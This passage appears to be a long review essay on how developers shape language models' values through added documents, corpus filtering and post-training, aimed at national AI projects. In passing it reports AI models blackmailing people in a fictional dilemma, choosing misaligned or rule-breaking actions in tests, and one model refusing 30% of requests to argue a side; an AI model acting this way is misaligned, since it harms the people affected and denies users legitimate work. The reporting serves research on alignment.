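The experiments by Tice and colleagues compare models with and without extra documents. They do not show that this content has to come before post-training or take the form of documents. A developer might get the same result by turning it into example answers and fine-tuning the finished assistant on them. Documents added at the end also worked, so most of the benefit does not depend on an early start, but it is still unclear whether the form of the text matters.

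*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on documents with training on chats. The researchers, at Anthropic, generated documents about the company's constitution, its written account of the character it wants its Claude models to have. They then converted each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents were clearly better at recalling what the constitution says, but only slightly better on open-ended questions, which are closer to a test of behaviour.

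Training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs also reduced how often a model blackmailed someone in a fictional dilemma, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, a better result than Tice and colleagues got with fiction. Anthropic used larger models, which may learn more from stories.

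The strongest result in *Teaching Claude Why*, however, came from post-training. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The average rate of misconduct across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on ten times as many tokens in which the assistant simply behaved well in situations like those tests had lowered it only to 15%. Explaining the reasons for good conduct mattered more than the number of examples, and such explanations can be included in either pre-training or post-training data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved conduct outside the areas they had trained on.

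Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what the model itself thinks. This matters for any attempt to instil values, because the model had learned facts about a character without fully taking on the role. Similarly, other models had learned a country's norms but did not always follow them in their advice.

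### A test with a contested value

Concern for animals is closer to a national value than honesty is, because people disagree about how much concern is right. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents favourable to animal welfare and another on a similar number of questions and answers. A separate model graded both copies' responses to 26 dilemmas about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

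This comparison favours the documents, which contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage was also short-lived. After 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, they were 52% and nearly 52%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The starting model had already had its post-training, so the experiment shows how documents can affect a finished assistant but provides little evidence about early training.

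The study also found that documents describing compassion as a trait of AI assistants had a stronger effect than documents that only praised animal welfare. The training also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. That side effect was welcome, but training a model to respect elders, for example, might also make it more deferential to officials.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced the documents from a template in which they claimed that research had found compassion to be a natural result of good AI training. They attributed supporting findings to institutions picked at random from a list of 50, and found such appeals to authority especially effective. A government that copied this technique would be training its model on invented evidence, and the model might repeat it to citizens as fact.

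### Rules that nobody demonstrated

No set of documents can cover every situation, so a model needs to apply values in situations where nobody has shown it how. Baines and colleagues tested this ability with their fictional trading charter, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The documents covered all seven of its rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model of 27 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone apply them.

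The post-training method also mattered. In these runs, following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choices during training but to different choices in the test. The documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Some models that did reason in writing quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

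Other experiments with value documents in midtraining have gone better. Baines and colleagues cite two of them. In work by Chloe Li and colleagues, documents about a model's intended behaviour influenced what it learned from later examples. In work by Cho and colleagues, training on a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist pressure. Together, these studies support using documents and post-training to teach the same values. Documents do not appear to make up for post-training that is missing or works against them.

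### Values from the first token

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin and colleagues propose going much further than adding one per cent. They would present the whole corpus as the experience of a single character. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow the sentence "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". Much of the corpus would consist of scripted scenes in which this character talks with teachers, relatives and friends. The material would progress from simple to difficult, starting with definitions of honesty, then cases of corruption, then dilemmas in journalism or medicine.

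They expect a model with one strong default character to be harder to talk into another role, and they hope that bad characters would be less likely to develop if its values were settled from the start.

The experiments so far give this proposal limited support. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked better when used from the start than when added in later fine-tuning. But Tice and colleagues found that adding documents throughout training worked little better than adding them at the end, and that stories did worse than plain descriptions. Neither study tested the use of a single first-person character or an ordered corpus, the most original parts of the proposal.

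Nobody could rewrite trillions of tokens by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest using an existing language model. The new model would then absorb the values that the rewriting model acquired in its own post-training. A country that used an American or Chinese model could end up with a corpus in its own language that carried foreign values throughout. At the price Tice and colleagues paid for synthetic text, rewriting 2 trillion tokens, the size of TildeOpen's corpus, would cost about $1 million, and rewriting 15 trillion would cost about $7.5 million. A rich state could afford that, but it would have to pay again if it changed its mind about the values.

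### What carries over to national values

Tice and colleagues had a clear target, since hardly anyone disputes which answers to their questions are right. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. A country's citizens, however, disagree about religion, divorce and obedience to parents, so a team would have to pick one answer to each question before generating thousands of documents in its favour. It could instead write documents that show an assistant explaining several views fairly, but that would teach the model a way of handling disagreement rather than the majority's opinion.

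National values are also spread more widely through a corpus than descriptions of AI assistants are. A base model learns about AI assistants from a limited body of text, most of which a keyword search could find. Attitudes to family, authority and religion appear in novels, court reports, recipes and advice columns. New documents making up one per cent of the corpus would have to compete with all of these, and the experiments on AI conduct give little idea of how much effect they would have. A few million tokens of scripted news from state media did make Llama 2's answers about Chinese politics more favourable, but that was a narrow subject in a language the model had little training in. On this evidence, added text should work best on specific topics and in languages with little other text, and worst on broad moral attitudes in a major language.

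Even a small share of a model's training text can be a large amount for a small language. One per cent of TildeOpen's training text would be 20 billion tokens, about twice all the usable Latvian text that its developers found. Generating that much would cost around $10,000 at the same price. A bigger concern than the cost is that most of the Latvian the model read would be written by another language model. The choice of that model also matters. Using identical templates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a score of 47% with documents from a Google model, and 37% and 38% with documents from two competitors, though they trained only once on each set.

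A national project would probably get better results from documents that describe how its assistant behaves than from documents that praise the nation. Documents on animal welfare worked best when they were about AI assistants, and Anthropic's constitution also describes how one assistant should behave and why. The Swiss developers of Apertus have a suitable text in their charter, but they used it only in preference optimization. They could generate documents about an assistant that follows the charter, add them at the end of pre-training, and compare the resulting model's advice with that of a model trained on the charter only in post-training.

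## Removing text that carries unwanted values

Developers can also remove text that carries unwanted values. Tice and colleagues improved a model's conduct less by removing text about AI from its corpus than by adding good examples. Removal is still the more common method. China's standards require it, and many developers filter out insults and pornography. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to filtering, from lists of trusted sources to software that scores pages for toxicity. They found no mention of filtering for harmful text for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

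### What each step catches and wrongly removes

A filter often starts with web addresses, because checking an address takes almost no computation. A blocklist removes everything from a listed site, so blocking a state broadcaster removes its weather reports as well as its commentary. It also misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of China's state-coordinated text. Some developers instead list the sites they want. The developers of Bloom, a multilingual model from 2022, held hackathons at which language-technology communities chose web domains. Such a list keeps out most unwanted text, but it also excludes every site its compilers did not know about.

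Another method is to remove any sentence that contains a keyword, such as an entry in one widely used list of sexual terms. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied that list to web text, it removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Keywords help identify political views only when one side has its own vocabulary. A Russian page that calls the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" probably follows the official line, but opponents also use the phrase when they mock it.

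Tilde used topic clustering on its Russian text. This method finds documents on a subject even if they contain none of the listed words, but it cannot separate documents by which side of a dispute they take.

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled and gives each new text a score. The developer picks a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared two classifiers and two word lists on sentences from the web. One classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. All four filters let through a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. The filters are designed to detect hate, abuse or sex, and a political claim in ordinary language need not contain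 any of these. A government therefore cannot remove a political view with an off-the-shelf toxicity filter and would have to train a classifier on labelled examples of that view.

What gets removed can depend more on the filter than on the text. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms caught 99.3%, while the two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4%.

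Quality classifiers compare each page with a model of good writing and drop pages that differ too much. They remove far more text than toxicity classifiers do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a quality filter based on Wikipedia removed 11 to 17% of the sentences about each group of people, and one based on pages recommended on Reddit removed 33 to 45%, while the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. So a country could lose much more of its informal writing to a quality filter than to a political filter.

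Finally, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge a sample of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The team had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but since both kept most of them, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. They gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and a political slant as a reason to remove 17, though the difference between a viewpoint and a slant is largely subjective.

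### A filter in numbers

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and 5% of them carry an unwanted view. A filter removes 90% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the rest, which would be a good result for a political classifier. It removes 4.5 million documents that carry the view and 4.75 million that don't, so 51% of the documents it removes are mistakes. It also leaves in 500,000 documents that carry the view.

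The innocent share of what a filter removes is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{c\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of documents with the unwanted view, $c$ is the share of these that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. The rarer the view, the worse the result:

| Share of documents with the view | Unwanted documents removed | Innocent documents removed | Innocent share of removals | Unwanted documents left |
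|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 million | 4.75 million | 51% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 900,000 | 4.95 million | 85% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 5.0 million | 98% | 10,000 |

A second filter can restore some of the documents that were wrongly flagged. Suppose a slower classifier rechecks the 9.25 million flagged documents, confirming 90% of the unwanted ones and clearing 80% of the others. The developer then removes 5 million documents, 19% of them wrongly. However, 950,000 unwanted documents stay in the corpus instead of 500,000.

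People cannot reread all 9.25 million removed documents, which would take about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each. But a person could read 400 of them in a day, enough to estimate the share removed by mistake to within about five percentage points. China's standards do not require this check. Their sampling test covers only the text that remains, and in this example only 0.55% of that is unwanted, so the developer would pass easily and might never notice the 4.75 million documents removed by mistake.

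### Why removing a topic can leave the slant unchanged

The acceptable documents a filter removes by mistake are mostly those that resemble the unwanted ones, and criticism of a view resembles that view more than almost any other text does.

Suppose the corpus has 1 million documents against the view as well as the 5 million in favour. Ceron and colleagues measured stance as supporting minus opposing documents, divided by their total, which here gives 0.67. A topic filter that removes 90% of the documents on the subject leaves 500,000 in favour and 100,000 against, so the stance is still 0.67. The model will learn less about the subject, but with the same slant. Filtering changes the slant only if it removes a larger share of one side than of the other. If it removes 90% of the supporting documents but only 60% of the opposing ones, 500,000 and 400,000 remain, and the stance falls to 0.11.

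Removing text about a topic can still work when other text covers the same subject. TildeOpen's corpus has 33 other languages from which the model could learn about the war in Ukraine, but a project that works mainly in one language has no such substitute.

Language models are better than keywords at telling a supporter from a critic, and Ceron and colleagues have already used them to sort documents into left-leaning and right-leaning. A national project could filter by stance in the same way, but it would still have to decide whether to keep a novel whose villain defends the unwanted view, or a newspaper article that reports it without comment. Many values are also never stated as opinions. A cooking column may assume that the wife cooks without saying anything a classifier could mark as a position on the family, and a corpus may have millions of pages like it.

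### Filtering works well for narrow knowledge

The most successful filtering experiment targeted facts rather than values. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce a downloadable model without a narrow body of biological knowledge that people could misuse. They used another language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. They then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of these terms, which was less than 10% of the total. The strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a classifier reread those in the midtraining data and cleared nearly half.

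The team pre-trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. In the hardest test format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also stayed largely ignorant of the subject after further training on 300 million tokens about it, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

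This success depended on the kind of information the team removed. A precise technical fact appears in few documents and a model cannot work it out from the others, whereas respect for one's parents appears almost everywhere, so a model that lost half the examples could learn it from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or following a particular set of principles. As evidence, they cite models that Maini and colleagues trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

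They call this speculation, and the distinction is probably less clear than they suggest. Removing text about AI did change a tendency in Tice and colleagues' base model, which chose misaligned actions less often. But text about AI is unusually easy to find with keywords.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The same limit would apply to values, since a model trained without a foreign government's arguments can still repeat them once a web search brings them up.

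Developers can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). It suppressed the unwanted ability, harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did, and worked better in larger models. Token filtering would suit state propaganda, since most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched contained only passages of state text. But Rathi and Radford still call filtering "a blunt instrument", because their classifier finds text related to an ability, which is not quite the same as the text that produces it.

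### When toxic text made a model easier to correct

Some researchers argue that developers should leave bad text in. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a series of models, with about a billion parameters each, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

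They had a theory about why this might help. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The team measured the entanglement of concept $i$ by its greatest overlap with any other,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1. A value of 0 means that a developer can suppress the concept without touching the others, while a value near 1 means that suppressing it will damage something else. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added examples of it. They reasoned that a model which had seen little abuse would have a muddled concept of it, and that this would make the abuse hard to remove cleanly.

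They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which leaves the parameters unchanged and pushes the model's internal activity away from the "toxic" direction while it writes. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of what the models wrote after prompts about minority groups and other people who often face abuse.

| Treatment after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
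|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After each of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and was less effective at larger shares.

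The gain is less clear after accounting for side effects, because strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these did about equal damage. On the prompts in the table, the 4chan model still did much better, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. But its advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic replies, where it scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3.

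These were also very small models trained on little text, and abuse is a poor stand-in for a national value. Most people recognize an insult, and the developer wants less of it everywhere. For a disputed view on history or religion, a developer would first have to say what the model should do instead. The experiment does show that a base model's answers are a poor predictor of its behavior after post-training. A ministry comparing the two base models would have picked the one trained on the clean corpus, which was harder to correct.

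### Can a model recognize what it has never seen?

Before this experiment, *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a public training corpus, had already argued that a person can read something racist without adopting its views, and that models should learn to do the same. It acknowledged that the technology could not yet do this, and it left some material out of the corpus.

In *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, compares filtering before training to the burning of books under the Qin emperor in 213 BC, and says that a government which insists on censorship should apply it after training. The technical argument rests on an analogy with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by drawing a boundary between examples of each. With few examples on one side, it puts the boundary in the wrong place.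 On this view, a model that never saw unwanted text would be unable to tell where acceptable text ends, and post-training would have little knowledge of unwanted text to draw on.

Chang reports no experiment on language models. The one study Chang cites in support tested 204 image-recognition models and found that varied training data made them more robust, which is quite different from the claim about censorship. The analogy is also loose, because a language model is trained to predict text, not to draw a boundary.

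Li, Chen and colleagues ran a better test. They trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to see how well it separated toxic text from harmless text. The model with 25% 4chan text did better than the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average, so the clean model had formed most of the concept anyway. Real filters also miss some text, as in the worked example, where 500,000 documents got through, and people discuss racism in newspapers and court reports that no filter would remove. Chang is right that exposure helps, but there is little sign that a filtered model becomes unable to recognize what the developer took out.

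Chang also suggests that censorship makes it hard for authoritarian governments to develop accurate models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since built very capable models under China's filtering rules, so any general loss of ability must be modest.

### Explaining and translating an opposing view

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Longpre and colleagues found that filtering a corpus for toxicity made a model less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at identifying it and at generalizing to new tasks. One reason for such losses, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), is that aggressive filters also remove high-quality text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that few researchers had measured how these filters affect a model.

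Newer measurements suggest that how much a filter harms a model's abilities depends on how much it removes besides its target. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrow subject and saw no loss in other areas. Li, Chen and colleagues' models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose, and a moderate share even improved scores on a general knowledge test.

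For a national model, the loss would affect ordinary work. A Latvian journalist who asks a model to translate a statement from the Russian foreign ministry needs it to understand the ministry's euphemisms. A teacher may want it to explain why many Russians support the war. A moderator may want help spotting propaganda, which raises the same problem as filtering out toxic text. Removing the documents in which people make these arguments leaves the model with second-hand summaries, usually written by opponents.

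A developer could test whether a filter has weakened a model's ability to argue one side of a dispute by adapting *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025). The benchmark takes about 115,000 disputes from Wikipedia and has two requests for each, one asking the model to explain why a position is right and the other to defend the opposite. *VAL-Bench* tests whether a model holds to one view, so it gives low marks to models that argue both sides, but a translator or a teacher needs a model that can argue both. The developer could instead give the paired requests to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and have people from each side grade the answers. Refusals would have to be counted separately, because they don't show what a model knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 30% of the requests.

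A model may be able to learn from unwanted text without learning to write it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes continued pre-training on toxic Reddit posts with a changed loss. Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. For tokens that are definitely toxic, one version of the method lowers $-\log(1-p)$ instead, which makes the model less likely to write them. The toxic words remain in the context, so the model can still use them to predict the harmless words that follow. Applied to propaganda, this would let a model read a foreign ministry's statement and learn from the replies to it. But somebody must still label the unwanted tokens, which is difficult because text that expresses a view can be hard to tell from text that criticizes it.

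### The case for filtering anyway

Supporters of filtering can reply that some text does not express anyone's opinion. Troll farms publish falsehoods in bulk, and language models have made such text very cheap to produce. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a model may take in more of these falsehoods than people do, because it does not get bored by repetition. A reader who sees the same odd claim on 500 websites may become suspicious, whereas in pre-training each copy raises the probability the model assigns to the claim.

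Developers also cannot write a corrective example for every question that a false story affects. A false story about a minister, for example, can affect answers about the minister's party, a bank or an election. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues supports this concern, because general post-training did not undo the effect of the scripted news.

This is a good argument for removing specific falsehoods, because there are so many of them. It is weaker for values, because a few general principles can cover many situations. For example, training on Anthropic's chats about ethical dilemmas improved conduct in situations that looked quite different from the examples.

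Developers could also filter coordinated text by its repeated wording rather than its opinions. Waight and colleagues found state-scripted passages by searching for shared strings of words. A developer could do the same for any passage that hundreds of sites print within a few days, and delete all but one copy so that the model can still recognize the claim. This would sometimes also remove articles by critics who quote the passage at length. But an outsider can check whether two pages share a paragraph, which is much harder to dispute than whether a page is unpatriotic.

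## How post-training sets and shifts values

A developer who cannot change a model's pre-training corpus, or who still dislikes the model's answers after changing it, has to adjust the base model through post-training. The effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends mainly on the content of the example answers. Preference optimization usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty explains much of what experimenters have found.

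### How a reward changes the odds

Preference optimization starts from a reference model, usually the one that SFT has just produced. Each answer has a reward, a number for how much the judges would like it. In the form that Bhatia and colleagues give for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

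for a request $x$. The left-hand sum is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers $y$. The right-hand sum, called the KL divergence, is zero while the new model gives every answer the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the two move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the same value for every answer. Setting it equal for two answers $a$ and $b$ and rearranging gives

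$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on $\beta$.

Suppose the SFT model opposes a policy in 90% of its answers and supports it in 10%, and a government wants the reverse. The odds of support must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If all answers with the same stance earn the same reward, supportive answers need a reward about $4.4\beta$ higher than opposing ones, since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4.

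A reward difference of $4.4\beta$ can be small. Under the usual assumption, a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, $4.4\beta$ is 0.44, which corresponds to judges who prefer the supportive answer 61% of the time. If training runs until nothing more improves, that 61% majority can therefore move the model from giving the supportive answer 10% of the time to giving it 90% of the time. Ordinary preference optimization would not give a government a model that reflects how its citizens divide on a question.

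Rare stances are harder to promote. The formula multiplies the old odds, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A stance that the reference model takes once in 1,000 answers needs a reward difference of about $9.1\beta$ to reach 90%. In practice, PPO also rewards only answers that the model itself has written, so it cannot reward a stance that never appears among a few hundred sampled answers. DPO avoids this by training on pairs of answers that somebody else can supply, although its ideal end point has the same formula. A developer can also use SFT first to make the stance more common.

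### Fine-tuning sets stances early

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through both steps. They started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, from the prompts that called for judgement. They then trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and asked copies saved during training all 550 questions. GPT-4o classified the stances, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers in 92% of a sample of 100.

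The SFT experiments used two popular datasets: WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises in following instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability in the same model but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

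Nobody built either dataset to teach political views, but a national project that fine-tunes on such a dataset to get a capable assistant will also give its model the political stances in the data. In WildChat, those stances come from an American company's model.

The researchers then applied preference optimization with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and largely stops pushing once the better answer leads by a set margin. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of support had changed by these amounts:

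| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. That is fair for DPO's effect on support, but a rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration.

They attribute the generally small changes to the data. In both datasets, the better and worse answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. In the odds formula, this makes the reward difference between stances close to zero, so the odds stay about the same.

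To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as better in one run and the opposing answers as better in another. DPO now had a strong effect. When they rewarded support, the smaller Llama model showed a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration. When they rewarded opposition, which the SFT model seldom expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The formula predicts this kind of asymmetry, because a reward that raises a stance's probability from 50% to 90% will raise one that starts at 10% only to 50%.

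SimPO raised support by 0.15, while PPO left the stances almost unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ allowed larger shifts with PPO, as the formula implies. The team found the opposite with DPO, perhaps because the formula describes the result of training to convergence, and a short run can stop well before that.

A government therefore cannot rely on preference optimization to instil a value just because its citizens judged the answers. If the answers they compare do not differ on that value, the model will mostly learn style from their judgements.

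Bhatia and colleagues' main conclusion is that SFT is the dominant influence on a model's values, but they compare SFT only with preference optimization and leave it to others to separate out the influence of pre-training. Their result is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its corpus, because a base model can lean consistently in one direction across issues while SFT determines how often it states a view at all.

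### Direct questions and indirect ones

Post-training may change a model's answer to a survey question without changing its answer when the question is worded differently. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects choices that have no right answer. They asked the small version of Olmo 3 to "choose a random popular butterfly" 30 times, then put the same choice into 30 everyday scenes, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenes. For a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but in only 13% of the scenes.

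The team called a preference deep if it stayed the same when the scene changed, and shallow if it did not. They used 4,442 such questions to count how many preferences of each kind the model had after each stage of training.

| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| End of post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added mostly shallow preferences. The SFT model's deepest preferences matched the base model's preferred answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. A preference for monarchs is not a moral value, so this is only weak evidence about national values. If national values follow the same pattern, a model could give the approved answer about respect for elders when asked directly but fail to apply it when helping someone plan a family dinner.

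Research on other biases gives the idea some support. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Models with the same pre-training but different fine-tuning data had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data but different pre-training.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which post-trained models show less explicit prejudice but keep implicit biases. In one study, models showed little prejudice when a text named a person's race but a great deal when the person wrote in African American English, particularly after training on human feedback. Powdthavee suspected a similar effect with words such as "bribe".

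Post-training can produce broad improvement rather than shallow effects, as Anthropic's chats about ethical dilemmas showed. A national project that fine-tunes only on survey-style questions and approved answers, without explanations, has less reason to expect this.

### Fine-tuning towards a survey's answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained two models on survey answers: Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and a Chinese Qwen 3 model with 4 billion. Each model answered 100 times as a member of each of 63 groups of Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people, defined by sex, age and education. The question was how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the answers with those of matching respondents in the World Values Survey. They measured the average distance the model's answers would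 have to move along the scale to reproduce the respondents' answers, as a share of the greatest possible distance.

For each model, the researchers chose the five groups it matched worst. These groups were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training examples paired a description of a group with that group's most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. There were 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and training took less than 15 minutes on a single chip.

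Bielik improved on all five groups, and its distance fell by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289, so most of the gap remained. Qwen got worse on four of its five groups. Its distance rose by 13.9% on average across all five, but this change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

As Bielik came to match Americans better, it matched Chinese groups worse: its distance from them rose by 50% on average, and its five worst-matched groups were now all older Chinese people. Its match to the Slovak groups, whose religiosity is closer to the American level, improved by 10% even though the training data included no Slovak examples. A Polish or American project might not need its model to match Chinese groups, but the results were also mixed within the target country: of the 12 American groups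 left out of the training data, Bielik matched six better and six worse.

Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement on an untrained question as evidence that Bielik learned general patterns in how Americans answer. But the side effects suggest that training simply made the model give higher numbers for everyone, which the researchers partly accept. That would improve results where people choose high numbers and worsen them in China, where 52% of respondents chose 1. A second test question, on which Americans tend to choose low numbers, would help distinguish the two explanations. Training on each group's most common answer is also an odd way to reproduce a spread of opinion, since it leaves out minority answers.

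The language of post-training examples may matter less than their content. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. Translating an American post-training dataset into Japanese would therefore be a poor way to give a model Japanese values.

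There is no simple rule for choosing better data. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They looked for measurable properties, such as varied vocabulary or similarity of meaning between examples, that correlated with better scores on cultural tests. These properties differed by language, model and test, so a national team would have to run its own trials.

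### Where Chinese models get their political answers

China's standards don't show whether Chinese models get their political answers from a filtered corpus or from post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Four of the base models were Chinese, two were American and one was French, and all had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

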